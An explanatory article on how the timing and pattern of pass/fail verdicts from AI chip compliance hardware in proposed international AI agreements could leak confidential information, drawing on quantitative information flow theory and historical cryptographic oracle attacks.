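# What the timing and pattern of AI chip compliance verdicts can reveal

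## What is a compliance verdict, and what is it supposed to keep secret?

A compliance verdict is the pass or fail answer that checking hardware gives about whether the use of AI chips followed an agreed rule. The idea comes from proposals for international agreements on AI, in which rival states limit what they do with their largest computers and each wants proof that the other complies. Inspectors with full access could supply that proof, but they would also see how the other side builds its AI systems. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) warns that so much openness could compromise national security and speed the transfer of technology between competitors. The proposed alternative is for hardware to examine the confidential evidence on site and release only the verdict.

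The prover is the state or company whose chips are checked and whose secrets could be exposed. The verifier receives the verdicts and wants to know whether the prover is keeping the rules. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements would make each state both prover and verifier.

### A cap on training computation

An AI accelerator is a chip that quickly multiplies large grids of numbers, which is most of the computation in modern AI. In a training run, thousands of accelerators work together for weeks or months to adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The total FLOP of a training run is a rough proxy for how capable the model will be. The EU's AI Act uses this total to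 put extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU relies on figures that developers report themselves.

Suppose two states agree that no training run may exceed 10^26 FLOP. The prover owns 20,000 accelerators, each of which sustains 5 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they perform 10^19 operations a second and would reach the cap after about 116 days. The verifier is entitled to know only whether the run stayed below the cap, and Petrie, Aarne and their co-authors want hardware to certify exactly that without revealing how many operations the run used. But the verifier can still estimate that number if it learns how many chips took part, how fast they are and on which days they ran.

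Both designs described below use two cryptographic tools. A cryptographic hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from any piece of data. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different string, and in practice nobody can find other data that gives the same string. A prover can therefore commit to data without showing them by handing over their hash. Anyone who later sees the data can recompute the hash and compare. An attestation is a device's signed statement about its identity and the software it runs. The device signs with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the statement.

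### The flexHEG design

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which checks compliance with a small processor placed beside the accelerator in a secure enclosure. Outsiders can audit this guarantee processor. If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, the device can erase its secret keys, after which it can no longer sign anything. In the more robust version, all data and instructions reach the accelerator through a component called the interlock, which the guarantee processor can read.

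For a cap on computation, the interlocks keep a distributed count. Each accelerator first switches off and on again to clear leftover data, and its interlock opens a new session with the counter at zero. The interlock then counts its own accelerator's operations. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every accelerator whose work could have influenced those data, with a count for each. The receiving interlock adds any accelerators missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for those already listed. Keeping separate counts prevents double counting. If one accelerator does 2,000 operations, passes the result to a neighbour that does 1,000 more, and then gets the result back, a single running total would reach 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000.

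A developer could still cheat by feeding in the product of an earlier run as ordinary training data. To prevent this, the interlock also hashes all outside data and logs the hash with the amount of data, and an auditor later confirms having inspected data with that hash. The rule could instead require outside data to be several months old. With a cap of 10^26 and a three-month wait, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 by chaining runs together.

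A signed certificate can accompany results when they leave the cluster. Petrie and Aarne let this certificate include the detailed log, so that people can later combine results without counting shared work twice. The log contains far more information than a verdict, with a separate count for each source, and takes up roughly 30 megabytes for a million sources. To produce a one-bit verdict instead, a guarantee processor has to add up the entries, compare the sum with the cap and sign only the outcome.

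### The network-tap design

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers it close to impossible for rival states to trust the same complex chip. The draft therefore leaves the accelerators alone and watches their cables. A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a link, and the check runs as follows:

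1. A tap sits on the link between a group of AI servers and the outside. It copies everything that crosses, including users' requests, the model's replies, file transfers and maintenance sessions.
2. The tap hashes this traffic in groups of packets, without interpreting the contents, and sends out only the hashes. An optical splitter gives prover and verifier the same signal, and the prover recomputes the hashes to make sure that the tap sent nothing else.
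3. The prover keeps the original traffic and writes a manifest, a record of what the hardware was doing and which hashes belong to which activity.
4. At any later date the verifier picks a random sample of hashes and sends the choice, over a one-way link, into an auditing environment, an isolated facility on the prover's premises. The prover supplies the matching records.
5. Inside, at least three computers from separate supply chains go to work: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each checks the records against the hashes, re-runs the AI computation and tests it against the rule.
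6. If the computers agree, the result goes to both parties. A clean result need contain only the challenged hashes. After a violation, the result could point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

The procedure can also end early. A record that is missing or does not match its hash counts as a failure by the prover. If a re-run does not reproduce the recorded output, the parties investigate, since the cause may be a false manifest or a technical fault. If the three computers disagree, nothing is sent, so the verifier in this design can see a third outcome besides pass and fail.

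Cankaya designed the system without a computation cap in mind. The draft treats total FLOP as too coarse a measure to catch covert development and calls for evidence that identifies every workload. To cover the training run in the example, the taps would have to surround a much larger group of machines, perhaps the whole cluster, or sit on the cluster's far faster internal links.

The two designs also differ in how much information the verifier receives during operation. A flexHEG owner can keep a certificate private until they need to prove something. A tap sends hashes continuously, and if each hash covers a fixed number of bytes, the verifier can count them to learn how much traffic there was. In Cankaya's design, the prover's own equipment re-sends the hashes, in batches or at random times if necessary, which makes the timing of the traffic less precise but still reveals the daily total.

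### What the prover wants to hide

For Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, confidentiality means above all the protection of models, data and code from theft. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that is building a pilot verification system, has a similar list: Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* would withhold model weights, training and customer data, the sets of questions that developers use to test models, and details of infrastructure that have no bearing on the claim. Between rival states the list grows longer:

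- The model's weights. Whoever copies them has the model without having paid for the training run.
- Methods, meaning the code, the structure of the model and the choice of training data, which let one developer get more out of the same chips than another.
- The size and dates of training runs, from which a rival can guess how strong the next model will be and when it will appear.
- Military and intelligence use. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that future treaties may have to cover even that. A sudden rise in computation during a crisis would interest an adversary whatever the chips were computing.
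- Outages, which show how reliable the prover's hardware and power supply are, and when a data centre is out of action.
- Cryptographic keys. A thief with a device's signing key could forge its verdicts, and one with the keys that encrypt traffic between accelerators could read the traffic.

These secrets differ greatly in size, which matters when information leaks slowly. Weights that fill one terabyte amount to eight trillion bits. A typical encryption key has 256 bits, and the answer to "is a large training run under way this week?" has one. A verifier who gained one useful bit a day would have the key in under nine months but would need some 22 billion years to get the weights. A stream of verdicts is therefore a poor way to steal a model, though it could be quite a good way to learn dates, sizes and habits. The auditing environment needs the strictest protection because the verifier's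 programmable equipment works directly on weights and customer data there. Cankaya considers a leak of even a few bits from this environment potentially serious.

### Three kinds of verifier

Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which the verifier is a government colluding with all its domestic companies to steal weights, code and training data. Milder cases are at least as likely, and the prover needs different defences against each.

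An honest verifier who infers sends only the agreed requests and installs clean equipment, but records everything that arrives and lets analysts study it. None of this breaks a rule, and the prover cannot detect it.

A verifier can also follow the protocol but use the choices it leaves open to ask revealing questions. If the verifier may set the threshold, then after a pass at 10^26 FLOP it can ask about 5 × 10^25, then half of that, and so on until it learns the size of the run. The prover at least sees the questions and can object to them. In the tap design, the choice of hashes gives the verifier similar freedom, which random sampling limits if it is truly random.

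The third case is a verifier whose equipment is malicious. A doctored tap could send its hashes a little early or late to encode a secret. Cankaya's taps also send no timestamps, because the last digits of a very precise time could carry a message that nobody can check. A doctored computer in the auditing environment could deliberately return a wrong result so that the comparison fails and no answer comes out. Each such fault can pass one bit to the verifier, and Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate before treating them as suspicious. A verifier who wants the agreement to survive cannot risk being caught even once, so defences that only make detection likely still deter cheating, though they cannot undo a leak that has already happened.

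A side channel is an unintended observable effect that depends on a secret, such as how long a check takes. A covert channel is a route that a malicious component deliberately uses to send information it is not allowed to send. Honest and merely inquisitive verifiers can learn only from the answers themselves and from side channels.

### What surrounds the one-bit answer

Neither design can deliver a one-bit verdict without other observable information. Someone requests the check, the check takes time, the signed answer is sent at a particular time, and other devices are going through the same process. The table gives an invented example of each observable for the capped training run.

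| Observable | What it could suggest |
|---|---|
| Request: when and how often a party asks for a verdict | A developer who asks only when a run is complete gives away the end date |
| Duration: how long the check takes | A slow answer may mean a longer log, and so a bigger run |
| Release time: when the answer comes out | A certificate that appears at irregular intervals follows the rhythm of the work |
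| Metadata: device identity, firmware version, counter, timestamp, signature | Distinct device identities let the verifier count the chips in use |
| Absence: an expected message that does not come | The device has failed, lost power or suffered tampering |
| Correlation: how answers from many devices line up | Devices that fall silent and return together probably share a job or a power line |

The designers know about part of this. Petrie and Aarne require the guarantee processor to do its cryptography without revealing information through timing or power use. But they also suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that somebody investigate any accelerator that fails to send it on time. The signal works only if the verifier notices when it is missing, so the verifier will also learn about harmless outages. Petrie and colleagues also propose compulsory firmware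 updates, perhaps every three months, which means that even a version number shows which machines have had their maintenance.

### How far these systems have got

As of December 2026, no treaty uses compliance verdicts and neither design is in use. Claims about what the verdicts leak therefore rest on theory, published designs, attacks on comparable devices and nuclear inspectors' experience with similar instruments. The United States and China have made a little diplomatic progress. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how this would work.

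On-chip counting of operations, which the flexHEG example needs, is the less mature of the two approaches. Ansari considers it technically plausible but says it has no working prototypes, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. An early flexHEG prototype exists, but it measures the chip's power consumption. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for deployment at scale by 2027, a target that now looks very hard to meet.

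Network taps are further along in development because other industries already use them. Cankaya gives the example of Deutsche Börse, which captures exchange traffic in Frankfurt with 60 taps. A tap that hashes everything at full speed and withstands a hostile state is harder to build, and Cankaya knows of no commercial product that does the hashing. Amodo is building a pilot with taps and re-computation on one rack of Nvidia H200 accelerators. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded red team, whose job is to break the system, controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes.

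Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, give no date in their late-November paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that it will take more research and testing to find arrangements both countries can accept.

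## How many bits can a stream of verdicts leak?

Leakage is the reduction in an observer's uncertainty about a secret. An observer learns one bit from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Quantitative information flow, the field that measures leakage, treats any system as a channel that takes in a secret and produces something observable. A table lists how likely each observation is for each possible secret. The observation can be a printed word, a delay or the absence of output, so the same mathematics covers a verdict's content, its timing and whether it appears at all. The field's main results are theorems, which hold for any device that meets their assumptions.

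### Four measures of a leak

In an invented example, the verifier believes that a training run has one of eight possible sizes, all equally likely. Six are below the cap and two are above it. The hardware outputs a pass or fail verdict, which is always right.

Shannon entropy measures the average uncertainty before the verdict arrives. With X for the secret and p(x) for the probability of each value, the formula is

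H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x)

Eight equally likely sizes have an entropy of 3 bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to single one out. If the verifier were already 93% sure of one size and gave the other seven 1% each, the entropy would be only 0.56 bits.

Mutual information is the part of that entropy which the observation, Y, removes on average:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Eight equally likely sizes give 3 bits of uncertainty before the verdict. A pass leaves six possible sizes, or 2.58 bits, and happens three times in four. A fail leaves two, or 1 bit. The average remaining uncertainty is 2.19 bits, so the verdict leaks an average of 0.81 bits.

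Min-entropy leakage describes an observer who has a single guess. V(X) is the chance that the best guess is right before the verdict, and V(X|Y) is the average chance after it:

L = log2( V(X|Y) / V(X) )

The observer's chance of guessing correctly starts at 1 in 8. It rises to 1 in 6 after a pass and 1 in 2 after a fail, which averages 1 in 4 when weighted by how likely each verdict is. The verdict therefore doubles the observer's chance on average, which amounts to a leak of 1 bit.

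All three figures depend on what the verifier believed beforehand. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the worst case over all prior beliefs:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

An accurate pass/fail verdict has a capacity of 1 bit, the most it can reveal, and it reveals that much when the verifier thinks both answers are equally likely. If the device gave the wrong answer one time in ten, the capacity would fall to 0.53 bits. A prover cannot know what the other side's intelligence services have already found out, so it is safer to negotiate over capacity, which doesn't depend on what the verifier already believes.

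### When an average looks safe

Mutual information can understate how serious a leak is. Bultan (2021), in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with two programs devised by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith. Suppose both handle a 256-bit encryption key. The first prints the whole key if the key is divisible by eight and otherwise prints the number 1. The second always prints the key's last 33 bits. Measured by mutual information, the first leaks about 32.2 bits and the second 33, so the second looks slightly worse. But the first reveals the entire key one time in eight, while the second always leaves 223 bits unknown, which is too many to guess. Min-entropy leakage reflects this difference: it is 253 bits for the first program and 33 for the second. A verification device would behave like the first program if a rare crash copied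 the device's memory into an error report.

Min-entropy still assumes that the observer wants the exact secret. A rival might be content with the finishing date of a training run to within a month, and have no use for the precise number of operations. A gain function, g(w,x), expresses such preferences by putting a value on each guess w for each true secret x. The observer then picks the guess with the highest expected value:

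V_g = max over w of Σ p(x) g(w,x)

Leakage is how much this value grows after the observation. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues show in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* that the choice between measuring this growth as a ratio and as a difference matters. In their example, a system holds 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals one of the passwords, chosen at random. For a thief who needs all 1,000 passwords, the chance of success rises from 2^−10000 to 2^−9990, which is still hopeless. For a thief who needs only one account, no matter whose, it rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. Both chances grow by a factor of 1,024, so the ratio gives a leak of 10 bits in each case. The difference between the probabilities before and after the leak shows that only the second thief gained anything meaningful, since it is about 0.999 for that thief and almost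 zero for the first.

A bound in bits limits how much the verdicts can improve an observer's odds of guessing the prover's secrets, but the prover still has to determine which correct guesses would harm it.

### Counting the outcomes

If an observer can tell k outcomes apart, we can put an upper limit on the leakage without knowing how the device works. A deterministic system always produces the same outcome from the same secret, so it sorts the possible secrets into at most k groups, and the observer learns only which group the secret is in. Because mutual information is symmetric, the leakage I(X;Y) also equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), where X is the secret and Y is the outcome. In a deterministic system H(Y|X) is zero, so the leakage equals the entropy of the outcome. That entropy is at most log2(k) bits, which it reaches when all k outcomes are equally likely.

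The same limit applies to an observer who gets one guess. Each of the k outcomes has one best guess, and no guess had more than a V(X) chance of being right beforehand. Even if the observer succeeded every time the true value matched one of these k guesses, the overall chance of success would be at most k times V(X), an improvement of at most log2(k) bits. Both arguments hold even if the device behaves randomly. Alvim and colleagues cite a theorem that extends the limit to every gain function with values between 0 and 1, provided the growth in gain is measured as a ratio.

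A series of n pass/fail verdicts has 2^n possible sequences, so it can leak at most n bits. Daily verdicts for a year can leak at most 365 bits. If the device can also give no answer, as happens in Cankaya's auditing environment when the three computers disagree, each day has three possible outcomes, and the maximum rises to log2(3), or about 1.58 bits, per day and about 579 bits per year.

Most verdicts would fall far short of this. The 20,000 accelerators in the capped training run need about 116 days to reach the cap, so a verifier who knows the inventory can be certain of a pass on day 30. A pass that was certain carries 0 bits. If instead each verdict independently fails 0.1% of the time, its entropy is

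0.001 × log2(1/0.001) + 0.999 × log2(1/0.999) ≈ 0.011 bits

or about 4 bits over a year of daily verdicts. This too is an average: a pass conveys about 0.0014 bits and a failure about 10. And the 0.011 bits are only an upper limit on the leakage. If random hardware faults cause the failures, they tell the verifier nothing about the training run.

A verdict's release time can carry far more information than the verdict itself. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a verdict that can be released in any one of them can leak up to log2(86,400), or 16.4, additional bits. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (Américo, Alvim and McIver, 2018) models this kind of side channel as two channels in parallel. Both receive the same secret, one produces the official output and the other the timing, and the observer sees both results. Two possible verdicts and 86,400 possible release times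 make 172,800 pairs, so the maximum is 17.4 bits a day, of which the verdict contributes one, or about 6,350 bits a year.

Reading the clock more precisely raises the limit on leakage only slowly. Times to the nearest hour allow at most 4.6 bits a day, and times to the nearest millisecond at most 26.4. Timing reaches these limits only if every moment is equally likely and the secret determines the exact moment. If an ordinary device's timing varied among only eight different seconds, it could add at most 3 bits.

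### Repetition and correlation

In *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics*, Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2024) study how leakage grows with repeated noisy observations of the same secret. One of their examples is a survey in which half the participants have a criminal record. To protect them, the publisher flips each yes-or-no answer with a probability of 1 in 6. One published answer then leaks 0.35 bits about a participant. If the publisher releases a second version of the answer, randomized independently, the two together leak 0.55 bits, and ten versions leak 0.97. The total can't reach ten times 0.35 bits because the secret contains only one bit.

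Taylor and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. As observations accumulate, average leakage approaches the full information in the secret, or as much of it as the observations can distinguish. The remaining gap shrinks exponentially with the number of observations. The rate depends on the Chernoff information of the most similar pair of secrets, which measures how easily one can tell apart the observations that the two secrets produce. In an individual case, the observer can also become less certain. In the survey, for example, a "no" followed by a "yes" returns the odds to 50–50. But a prover who relies on noise to hide a fixed fact, such as the size of a finished training run, only delays its disclosure.

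If the secret changes over time, such as a workload that is new each week, each week's verdicts can leak new information. The only limit on the total is then the n-bit ceiling.

The rule for combining two observations is

I(X;Y1,Y2) = I(X;Y1) + I(X;Y2|Y1)

where the last term is what the second observation adds for someone who has already seen the first. It can be less than the second observation would leak by itself, as in the survey. It can also be more. Américo and colleagues describe a well-known puzzle in which four cryptographers dine together and want to know whether one of them or the National Security Agency has paid, without exposing a colleague who did. Each tosses a coin and shows it only to the neighbour on the right. Each then announces whether the two coins they can see differ, except that a cryptographer who has paid announces the opposite. One announcement alone looks like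 another coin toss and leaks nothing. Around a full circle, however, the number of honest "differ" announcements is always even, so an odd number proves that one of the four has paid.

Two streams of verdicts could each pass a leakage test separately and still leak together, so adding up their measured leakages can underestimate the total. Adding up their ceilings is safe, because the number of combined outcomes can never exceed the product of the numbers of outcomes for each stream, but the sum may be far too high. For example, ten devices that each fail 0.1% of the time have a joint entropy of 0.11 bits if they fail independently, but only 0.011 bits if they share a power line and always fail together.

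### Observers who choose their questions

An adaptive observer chooses each question based on earlier answers. Köpf and Basin's *An Information-Theoretic Model for Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks* represents this as a tree. Each question divides the possible secrets into blocks, the answer reveals which block holds the true one, and the next question splits that block further. In a small example, there are four possible keys, numbered 1 to 4, and three permitted questions: "is it 1?", "is it 1 or 2?" and "is it 4?" An observer who starts with "is it 1 or 2?" can always find the key with one more question, asking "is it 1?" after a yes or "is it 4?" after a no, while an observer who has to submit the whole list in advance needs all three.

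Köpf and Basin use such trees to calculate how much uncertainty remains after n questions of the best possible attack. They tried this on simulated circuits with keys of 2 to 8 bits, where the observer counts the clock ticks a calculation takes. In a simple multiplier, the running time reveals how many of the key's bits are ones. In circuits for finite-field arithmetic, which many encryption schemes use, one measurement revealed more than that, and a second could reveal everything that was left. The method has to list every possible key, so it does not scale to keys of realistic length, and extrapolating from the small circuits is unreliable. The experiment is still evidence that a few well-chosen questions can be enough to reveal a key.

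Choosing each question based on earlier answers does not raise the limit of n bits, because n binary answers can still form at most 2^n sequences. It does help the observer get close to that limit. For example, a verifier can set each new threshold to halve the range of values still possible.

Boreale and Pampaloni (2015), in *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, extended the model to random answers and any prior beliefs. They found that choosing each question based on earlier answers saves questions but reveals nothing that a long enough fixed list would miss. If an adaptive strategy has l steps and draws on m different questions, a fixed list of m × l questions extracts at least as much information. With a deterministic system, asking each of the m questions once is enough. The saving can still be large. In one of their examples, one of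 N envelopes contains a secret and each of the others contains a note saying where it is. An adaptive observer needs to open at most two envelopes, while one who ignores the notes may have to open N − 1.

A second example shows that limiting the number of questions may reduce a leak only slightly. An attacker wants to find one person among ten hospital records, which takes 3.32 bits, and can ask about postcode, age and discharge date. Asking all three questions yields 2.92 bits. An attacker who can ask only two, and chooses the second after seeing the first answer, still learns 2.45 bits. If the hospital also adds a random error of up to a year to each age, the same strategy yields 2.31 bits.

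Boreale and Pampaloni show that every observer with unlimited questions reaches the same maximum of log2(K) bits, where K is the number of groups of secrets that some permitted question can tell apart. A prover who can restrict the questions can therefore limit the leak. If the verifier may only ask whether a finished run exceeded one fixed cap, K is 2, and a thousand repetitions still leak at most 1 bit. The theorem assumes that the secret stays fixed, which fails for a training run that grows between verdicts, and that the device has no memory, which fails for a guarantee processor with a running counter. The bound from simply counting outcomes still holds in both cases.

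### What a bit is worth

The harm from a given number of bits depends on the size of the secret. The table shows the minimum time each of three channels would need, at full capacity, to transmit a yes-or-no answer, a key or a model's weights.

| Secret | Size in bits | One pass/fail verdict a day | One verdict a day, timed to the second | 5 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a large training run under way? | 1 | 1 day | 1 day | 0.0002 seconds |
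| Encryption key | 256 | 256 days | 15 days | 0.05 seconds |
| 70 billion one-byte weights | 560 billion | 1.5 billion years | 88 million years | 3.5 years |

The rate in the last column comes from *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper on how a prover might smuggle data past network taps. MIRI would tolerate a few kilobits per second of hidden traffic because model weights would take over three years to leak at that rate. It estimates that the components needed to keep hidden traffic to that level would cost less than 1% as much as the monitored cluster. That tradeoff is sensible when the concern is hidden training or the transfer of whole models, but the rate is too high for a device that holds signing keys, because a key would leak in a twentieth of a second.

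The times for the key and the weights apply only if something deliberately encodes the secret in the verdicts. An honest device whose release times don't depend on its key will never reveal the key, however long it runs. The question in the top row doesn't require deliberate encoding, because an ordinary change in the timing of the verdicts may be enough to answer it.

Another advantage of keys over weights is that their owner can replace them. Backes and Köpf (2008) point out that the number of measurements an attacker can make may be naturally limited, for example by how often a system reuses a session key. At 17.4 bits a day, a key that the prover replaces every week leaks at most 122 of its 256 bits, which leaves 134, still too many to guess. A key used for a month could leak completely. Replacement cannot protect the date of a training run, because the prover cannot change the date after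 it leaks.

### What a treaty would need from a bound

A count of outcomes is reliable only if it includes error messages, silences, accompanying data and every release time that the receiver could tell apart, as well as pass and fail. It also needs a maximum number of messages, either for the life of the treaty or for the life of the secret.

Having experts search the chip's design for leaks may not be able to replace the list. Boreale and Pampaloni show that, for a device described by a compact logical formula, it is NP-hard to decide whether any single question leaks anything about even a one-bit secret. No known method solves such problems efficiently in every case. An engineer could still prove that a particular simple device is safe, which is a reason to keep the part that emits verdicts very simple.

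The bound should be a channel capacity, so that it holds whatever the verifier already knows. Alvim and colleagues prove that this capacity also limits leakage about secrets the device never handles, whatever their correlation with the data it does handle. For instance, a device that sees only operation counts may leak something about a power shortage, because the two are correlated. The parties would have to recalculate the bound whenever they change the equipment. Américo and colleagues show that a system's total leakage can increase when engineers replace one component with another that is more secure by itself.

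Finally, something has to enforce the limit physically. For a noisy analogue signal, the Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the capacity as C = B × log2(1 + S/N), where B is the bandwidth and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. MIRI calculates that limiting a one-gigahertz band to 1 kilobit per second requires a signal 62 decibels weaker than the jamming noise, or less than a millionth of the noise's power. For verdicts, the equivalent is equipment that cannot send more messages than the parties agreed, or send them at other times.

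The parties to a treaty could then calculate the most its verdicts could leak. One verdict a month for ten years leaks at most 120 bits if each arrives at a fixed moment and is always either pass or fail. If the device may also stay silent, the maximum is 190 bits. If each verdict may arrive in any second of a 30-day month, the maximum rises to nearly 2,700 bits.

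## What can a verifier learn by asking again with a different question?

A verifier who is allowed to change the question can use yes-or-no answers to measure a secret number. Suppose a finished training run used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, under a cap of 10^26. The verifier knows only that the total lies between 10^25 and 10^27, but can name any threshold and learn from the hardware whether the total is below it.

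The fastest method is binary search, in which each question cuts the remaining range in half. Because this range spans a factor of 100, from 10^25 to 10^27, the verifier splits it at the geometric midpoint and starts at 10^26.

| Question | Threshold (× 10^25 FLOP) | Below it? | Range left (× 10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | yes | 1 to 10 |
| 2 | 3.16 | no | 3.16 to 10 |
| 3 | 5.62 | yes | 3.16 to 5.62 |
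| 4 | 4.22 | yes | 3.16 to 4.22 |
| 5 | 3.65 | no | 3.65 to 4.22 |
| 6 | 3.92 | no | 3.92 to 4.22 |
| 7 | 4.07 | yes | 3.92 to 4.07 |
| 8 | 3.995 | no | 3.995 to 4.07 |
| 9 | 4.032 | yes | 3.995 to 4.032 |

After nine answers, the ends of the range differ by less than 1%, though only the first of the nine questions concerned the treaty. Ten more answers would bring the difference below 0.001%. A verifier who had to submit all its thresholds in advance, spaced 1% apart, would need 462 of them.

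The method works on any number that a question can contain, including a date. By changing the date in "Had the run passed 10^25 FLOP by 1 July?", a verifier can learn from nine answers which day of the year the run passed that threshold.

If the check is deterministic, the verifier learns nothing by repeating the original question about an unchanged record, because the answer is always the same. But if a run is unfinished and the verifier asks every day whether its total has passed 10^25, the day the answer changes shows how fast the run is growing.

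### When some answers are wrong

Hardware may give wrong answers because of faults, or because its designers added random errors to protect the secret. One wrong answer makes an ordinary binary search permanently discard the half of the range that contains the secret. Gretta and Price (2024), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, analyse a method that recovers from such errors. The searcher assigns a probability to every range that could contain the secret and asks about the point with half the probability on each side. If 40% of answers are wrong, the searcher multiplies the probabilities on the side the answer favours by 1.2 and those on the other side by 0.8. Later answers gradually correct a wrong one.

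The number of questions is roughly

log2(n) / C

where n is the number of ranges to tell apart and C is the capacity of one answer in bits. Gretta and Price prove that no method can do much better when n is large, and a searcher who wants to be very sure of the result needs some extra questions. By this formula, the nine questions in the example become about 17 if one answer in ten is wrong, 310 if 40% are wrong and 31,000 if 49% are wrong. Random errors therefore protect a secret only if something also limits the number of questions.

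The formula assumes that each answer has its own independent error. A device could instead store its first answer to a question and repeat it, but the verifier could defeat this by moving the threshold slightly. A better defence is to draw one random offset for each record, add it to the true total and answer every question from the altered figure. The verifier can then learn only the altered figure, however many questions it asks. But the offset has to be about as large as the uncertainty the prover wants to preserve, and a large offset makes the verdict unreliable for any run near the cap.

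### Subtracting one answer from another

A verifier can learn a detail by comparing the answers to two questions that each look harmless. Suppose the verifier may choose which of the 20,000 accelerators to include in a total. One accelerator contributes 0.005% of the work. Seventeen answers narrow the total for the whole cluster to a range of 0.0035%. The verifier then asks whether the total without accelerator 7 is below the lower end of that range. Accelerator 7 was working if the answer is yes and idle if it is no. Checking each further accelerator takes one more question.

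This is a differencing attack, and it needs even fewer questions to isolate a day or a job. In a run that lasted 100 days, each day contributes 1% of the total, so a verifier can learn whether the cluster worked on 3 March by asking nine questions about the total and one about the total without that day.

In *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, Hardt and Ullman prove that an analyst using a related strategy can recover almost all of a hidden sample of n records. The analyst asks what share of a population has some property, and a computer answers from the sample. In each round the analyst asks about n² questions, works out one record from the answers and leaves that record out of the next round's questions. The whole process takes about n³ questions, and the answers must stay accurate throughout. The proof assumes that secure encryption exists and that the computer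 has realistic processing power. The result concerns approximate percentages rather than pass/fail answers, so its numbers don't carry over to a treaty, but it shows that answers about large groups can expose individual records.

### Cryptography's experience with one-bit errors

Attackers have used one-bit answers against encryption software since the 1990s. RSA is an encryption method that treats a message as a very large number, m. A widely used standard adds random filler to the message and puts two fixed bytes, 00 and 02, at the front. A server that decrypted a message and did not find this format would often return an error. In 1998 Bleichenbacher, in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, showed how to decrypt an intercepted message with these errors alone:

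1. The attacker picks a number s and uses the public key to turn the encrypted m into an encrypted m × s. (RSA arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a number in the public key.)
2. The attacker sends the result to the server, which accepts or rejects the format.
3. If the server accepts it, m × s must start with 00 02 and so lies in a known, narrow band. Only certain intervals of m are compatible with that.
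4. The attacker uses those intervals to choose the next s. In the last phase each acceptance cuts the remaining interval roughly in half, until only one value of m is left.

Bleichenbacher expected the attack to take about a million queries for a 1,024-bit key, and trials with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys took between 300,000 and 2 million. Most queries yield little because only about one altered message in 65,000 starts with the right two bytes. The attack recovers one message or forges one signature at a time. It does not reveal the private key, as Red Hat's *The Marvin Attack* points out.

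*Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) describes an attack that needs even fewer queries. It targets CBC, a way of encrypting long messages in blocks. The sender fills up the last block with padding, for instance three bytes that each have the value 3. The receiver decrypts each block and combines it with the encrypted block before it, so altering the last byte of the earlier block changes the last byte of the decrypted text predictably. The attacker tries up to 256 alterations until the receiver accepts the padding. The decrypted byte is then most likely a 1, and undoing the alteration gives the original byte. Each byte takes 128 tries on average, so a block of eight bytes takes an average of 1,024 queries.

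The attack also works when the answers are unreliable. Sohl (2023), in *Exploiting Noisy Oracles with Bayesian Inference*, simulated it on a 16-byte block, which takes about 2,000 queries with perfect answers. When answers were right only 60% of the time, repeatedly testing every candidate byte took about half a million queries, while always testing the byte that currently looked most likely took just over 50,000.

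Such flaws were still turning up in 2025 and 2026. Red Hat's list of software vulnerable to a timing version of Bleichenbacher's attack has dozens of entries, including some from 2025 for the programming languages Java and Ruby. In April 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5504* (2026) reported a Vaudenay-style flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL. In June, Oracle's *CVE-2026-42768* (2026) reported a Bleichenbacher-style flaw in OpenSSL, one of the most widely used encryption libraries. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-42768* rates that flaw as low in severity because an attacker would have to supply the messages and see the resulting errors or output. OpenSSL (2026) disclosed another flaw the same day, which an attacker could exploit if an application gave any sign of whether decryption had worked. In August, Lutra Security's *Timing side-channel in RSA PKCS#1 v1.5 decryption in ocrypto* (2026) described another.

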